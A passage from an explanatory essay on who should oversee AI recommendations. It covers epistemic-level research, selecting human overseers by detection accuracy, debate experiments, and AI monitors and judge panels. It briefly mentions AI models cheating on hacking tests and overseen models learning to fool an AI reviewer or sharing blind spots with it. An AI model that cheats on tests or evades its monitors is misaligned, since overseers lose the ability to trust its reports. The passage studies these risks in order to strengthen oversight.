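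Teaching can also make people's beliefs more naive. In a 2008 study by Kienhues and colleagues, this happened to students with sophisticated beliefs about DNA fingerprinting after they read an ordinary textbook account, while students with naive beliefs became more sophisticated after reading a text that challenged the technique's reliability. A council that gave its best overseers a confident briefing on how its AI works might likewise make their beliefs about it more naive.

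A short course is unlikely to move people up the stages. Adults with degrees averaged Stage 4.3 in the interviews that King and Kitchener summarized. Even if they gained a quarter of a stage a year, they would need almost seven years to average Stage 6. A council could much more quickly teach its officers to repeat important questions without stating a preference.

### Choosing overseers by level

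If epistemic level changes slowly, an employer might prefer to hire people who already reason reflectively. To justify this, researchers would have to show that level predicts d′ on the employer's own kind of cases, even after accounting for subject knowledge and verbal ability, and that it predicts d′ better than a simpler test does.

Suppose overseers' d′ averages 1.0 with a standard deviation of 0.4, and epistemic level correlates with it at 0.2. An employer who hired the top fifth of applicants by level would raise average d′ by only about 0.11. If all overseers accepted 90% of the right recommendations, those hired this way would catch about 43% of the wrong ones, compared with 39% for average applicants. Hiring the top fifth on a test that correlated with d′ at 0.5 would raise the share caught to 50%.

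A sample of the job itself is the obvious candidate for a better test. *FindTheFlaws* (2025) provides reasoning with the errors already marked, and an employer could build a similar set from past cases. Applicants would judge flawed and sound explanations, and the employer could calculate their d′ directly. General reasoning tests look less promising. In Recchia and colleagues' first experiment, accuracy was only weakly related to numeracy (r = 0.25) and skill with syllogisms (r = 0.15), although four questions per person are too few to measure individual accuracy well.

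Applicants would also prepare for a test of epistemic level once jobs depended on it. The ranking test would be easy to coach for, and a coached applicant with a good memory could probably gain a stage even in the Reflective Judgment Interview. Applicants could practice for a job sample too, but they would be practicing something close to the work.

A cut-off could also exclude people the office needs. A benefits officer with 20 years' experience might get a low score for saying that a payment counts as income "because the regulations say so", yet spot a wrong income limit that a reflective newcomer would miss. A strict cut-off at Stage 6 would exclude even the average advanced doctoral student. The voting result suggests a less drastic approach, which is to give difficult cases to several people and combine their independent answers, though the office would have to pay for everyone's time.

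### Handing the reading to AI

OpenAI already has AI systems do most of the reading, and said in November 2026 that it monitors its frontier models in most internal and external settings. AISI, the UK's AI Security Institute, uses an AI monitor to check the reasoning and actions of models that take its hacking tests for signs of cheating.

AI judges did not consistently benefit from debate in Carro and colleagues' experiments. After reading the debates, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 79.0%, a drop that could be due to chance. The accuracy of the much smaller Gemma 3 4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Both larger models were still far more accurate than the human participants, so a judge can benefit less from an aid and still be the better judge. However, the comparison favors the models, because the researchers had arranged for about half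 the people to start with a false belief.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) gives a more optimistic view of AI judges, though it examines whether debate helps them score a stronger model's answers for training. It also cites work by Engels and colleagues that compared four methods for a weaker system to oversee a stronger one. Debate worked best, but all four methods worked less well as the stronger system improved.

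In 2026, AISI found that an AI reviewer missed more violations when it also read the full reasoning. According to Exame, AISI warns that models from the same family may share blind spots. OpenAI had temporarily asked AISI to use only OpenAI's models to process the full reasoning, which AISI says made its evaluations less effective and harder to compare.

Carro and colleagues' experiments with panels of AI judges support mixing models. The researchers gave some judges true beliefs about a topic and others false ones, and let them discuss each debate. In panels of seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4, outnumbered judges gave up their answer in 16.5% of cases when they were right but only 8.6% when they were wrong. In panels that mixed several companies' models, they gave it up in 11.1% of cases when they were right and 27.8% when they were wrong. Discussion made the mixed panels more accurate, but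 it didn't help the identical panels and may have made them less accurate.

People still have to decide whether to trust AI reviewers. If a reviewer explains why it flagged a case, people have to judge whether that explanation is well argued and faithful, just as they do with the overseen model's explanation. But they can also judge the reviewer by its track record on cases with known answers, as long as those cases resemble the real ones and the overseen models haven't learned to fool that reviewer.

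AI reviewers could help most with judging faithfulness if they ran experiments as well as reading explanations. A caseworker with forty files can't resubmit each claim dozens of times, but an AI reviewer could change the claimant's address, surname or age one at a time and report which changes altered the recommendation.
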